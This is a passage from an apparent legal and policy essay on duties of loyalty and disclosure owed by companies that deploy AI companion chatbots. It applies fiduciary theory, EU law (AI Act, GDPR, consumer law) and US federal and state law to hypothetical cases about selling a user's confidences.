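A patient has to tell her doctor things that could be used to hurt her, and she can't easily check the doctor's judgement. The law therefore treats the doctor as a fiduciary, someone who must act in the interests of a person who depends on them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the American legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that some online companies are in a similar position, because they invite trust and learn a great deal about their users, who learn little about them. He calls these companies information fiduciaries.

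Under Balkin's theory, companies that collect personal data would owe their users lighter duties than a doctor owes patients. Balkin accepts that they may make money from data and show advertisements, since users expect this, but they may not win people's trust and then use it against them. The theory fits a companion agent better than a search engine, because a companion agent invites users to confide in it as a friend. Balkin later added that anyone who receives the data should be bound by the same duties. Such a rule would have addressed much of the complaint about Character.AI's sale.

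In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader rule, that a company should not use people's data or design its products in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust it. Because the rule covers design, it could forbid a company from designing an agent that begs users to stay or times its questions for when they are grieving. Disclosure prevents neither practice. The rule would also apply whether or not users had read the company's policy.

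A duty of loyalty might be too strict in case C. If the sale is not in Mara's best interests, a strict duty would stop her from making a trade that she understands and wants. The rule for lawyers offers a partial solution. They may act despite some conflicts of interest if the client agrees after a full explanation. Under a similar rule, Mara could permit the sale, but that would not permit the company to exploit her low moods. A duty of loyalty could also be too weak if it required only good intentions. The clinic whose friendly agent secretly watched former patients for relapses might meet that standard, so the duty would also have to require candour.

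The best-known objection to giving companies a duty of loyalty to their users comes from Lina Khan and David Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of American companies already owe a duty of loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, who may profit when users are worse off. Khan and Pozen also argue that the comparison with doctors fails for a company like Facebook, which makes its money by holding people's attention and selling advertisers access to them. Putting users first would require it to give up much of its business. They argue that a legislature that left this business alone would therefore have to make the duty weak, and calling the company a fiduciary might then win it trust it had not earned. They would prefer to change the business models and reduce the power of the largest companies.

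Balkin replied that directors may pursue profit only within the law. A chemical company can't excuse a poisoned river by citing its shareholders, and a duty to users would limit directors in the same way. That seems a good answer to the point about shareholders, but not to the one about business models, which matters more or less for companion agents depending on how the deployer makes money. If subscriptions pay for Sam, the company can keep Mara's confidences and still make a profit, though it has some reason to make it hard for her to leave. The company in case A could obey a strict duty only by ending the sale, which is what such a duty ought to require. Khan and Pozen's warning applies most clearly to a company that has promised loyalty and has no other way to pay for a free companion.

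### European law

The European Union's AI Act deals with chatbots mainly through labels. Under Article 50, providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty was set to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in the spring to amend the Act before most of it took effect on that date. The European Commission originally proposed allowing more time for high-risk systems and for marking AI-generated content, but left the duty to identify a chatbot unchanged. As Figueroa notes, Article 50 doesn't cover advertising inside the conversation, and it doesn't cover the sale in case A either.

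Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, comes closer. It bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Figueroa thinks the ban depends too much on bad intent. The ban does cover techniques that merely have this effect, but they must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. If Mara sleeps better and never hears of the sale, Article 5 probably doesn't protect her, even though the company has wronged her.

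The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) argues that this list suits companion chatbots badly, because some vulnerabilities emerge only through the relationship. Mara, for example, may have become dependent on Sam over a year of evening conversations without being especially vulnerable when she downloaded the app.

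Figueroa therefore prefers consumer law. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads people if it hides its commercial intent and this is likely to lead them to a decision about a transaction they would not otherwise have made. That plainly covers the disguised advertisement for face cream. It covers Sam's questions only if using a free app and answering its questions counts as a transaction. An Italian case suggests that it can. In 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Facebook for stressing that the service was free without adequately telling people, as they signed up, that it would use their data commercially. Italy's highest administrative court upheld that part of the decision in 2021.

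Data protection law addresses hidden purposes most directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to tell people why it collects their data, to have a legal basis for each purpose, and not to reuse the data for an incompatible one. In April 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million under these rules. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its various uses of data as of February 2023, when the authority first blocked the app, and that its privacy policy and age checks were inadequate. The same rules would forbid secretly selling conversations, though the authority did not accuse Luka of doing so.

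In case A, the company would break the GDPR by hiding the sale. In case B, the buried notice would not make the sale lawful, because a request for consent must be clearly distinguishable from other matters, and using health data normally requires explicit consent. Case C comes close to meeting the regulation, since Mara can refuse without losing Sam, but the company would still need a separate legal basis for selling facts about her sister.

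### American law

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, including misleading silence, so it doesn't need a special law on companions to act against one that hides its purpose. In 2023 it acted against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had shared clients' health data with advertising platforms after promising to keep it private, and the company agreed to pay $7.8 million. An earlier case, against the retailer Sears, resembles case B. Sears had invited customers to join an online community and install software that recorded nearly everything they did on the internet, but it described the full extent of the tracking only in a long licence agreement. In 2009 the FTC charged that this was deceptive, and the settlement required Sears to disclose any such tracking prominently and outside the licence.

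The FTC may not use these powers on companions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how their companions make money and what they do with users' conversations, but this was a study and did not require the companies to change anything. Figueroa adds that in 2021 the Supreme Court curtailed the agency's power to recover money for consumers, though the agency can still write rules against particular practices. States have similar consumer protection laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that it had deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

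The new state laws on companion chatbots are narrower. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve laws require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI. According to IAPP's *chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (2026), the typical protections for adults are that disclosure and measures for users who mention self-harm. Most of the rules against manipulation protect only minors.

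The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Mara isn't misled about that, so the company may not owe her even this notice. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires that every user be told she is not communicating with a human when a conversation begins (once a day is enough) and every three hours if it continues. A New Yorker who talked to Sam for four hours would be told twice that it was a machine, but neither notice would tell her that its owner sold her answers.

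California's general privacy law requires larger businesses to tell people, when they collect personal information, what it is for and whether they sell it, and to let adults opt out of the sale. The law forbids case A, but a company in case B could largely comply by adding the required links, because it could keep selling the information of adults who don't opt out.

A second California law on companion chatbots goes much further for children, and may indirectly protect some adults. Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies may not sell personal information that a child gives a companion chatbot, or use it to target advertising at the child. They may show labelled advertisements related to goods the child mentions in that session,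 but may not build a profile from the mention. The law also bars chatbots from claiming a special relationship with the child, or asking for purchases as though the relationship depended on them.

A company that doesn't determine its users' ages has to apply these rules to everyone, so it could not sell Mara's answers even in case C, where she agrees. If it learns that she is an adult, the ban no longer protects her. Eichen and Leong note that phone apps will mostly receive a user's age bracket automatically, so few companies that want to sell adults' conversations will have much trouble telling which users are adults. The civil penalties are also set per affected *child*, at up to $15,000 for an intentional violation, and it is unclear what a company would pay for selling an adult's answers.

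The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) takes a different approach, restricting the friendship itself when the user is a minor. Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A companion may not imply that it has a personal relationship with a minor, ask unprompted questions about her feelings, or use personal matters she mentioned in an earlier session. An agent that obeyed could hardly use the reciprocity strategy. But these provisions do not cover advertising or the sale of chats, so a company could still sell whatever a teenager told its companion unless another law prevented it.

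The table shows what the main laws would require in the three commercial cases.

| Law | What it reaches | A: hidden sale | B: buried notice | C: open trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Hidden machine | An AI notice, unless obvious | The same | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Hidden purpose, if significant harm is likely | An end to the deception, if such harm is likely | The same | Nothing, unless the company also manipulates Mara harmfully |
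| GDPR | Hidden purpose | Disclosure and a legal basis for the sale | A clear, separate request for consent | Little more, except for facts about other people |
| FTC Act | Hidden purpose | Disclosure of the sale | A prominent disclosure | Probably nothing more |
| California, SB 243 | Hidden machine | A notice only if users might think Sam is human | The same | The same |
| California, Adam's Law (from July 2027) | Hidden purpose, for children and users of unknown age | No sale | No sale | No sale |
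| New York companion law of 2025 | Hidden machine | A daily notice, repeated every three hours | The same | The same |

Even where a law forbids the sale, Mara may have no claim of her own. Under SB 243, a user can sue only if she has suffered an "injury in fact", and a breach of the notice rule would rarely cause one. Adam's Law lets families sue over some harms, but only public prosecutors can enforce its ban on selling data. In Europe, Mara could complain to a regulator without showing that she was worse off, but she would have to prove damage to receive compensation, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR is not enough by itself.
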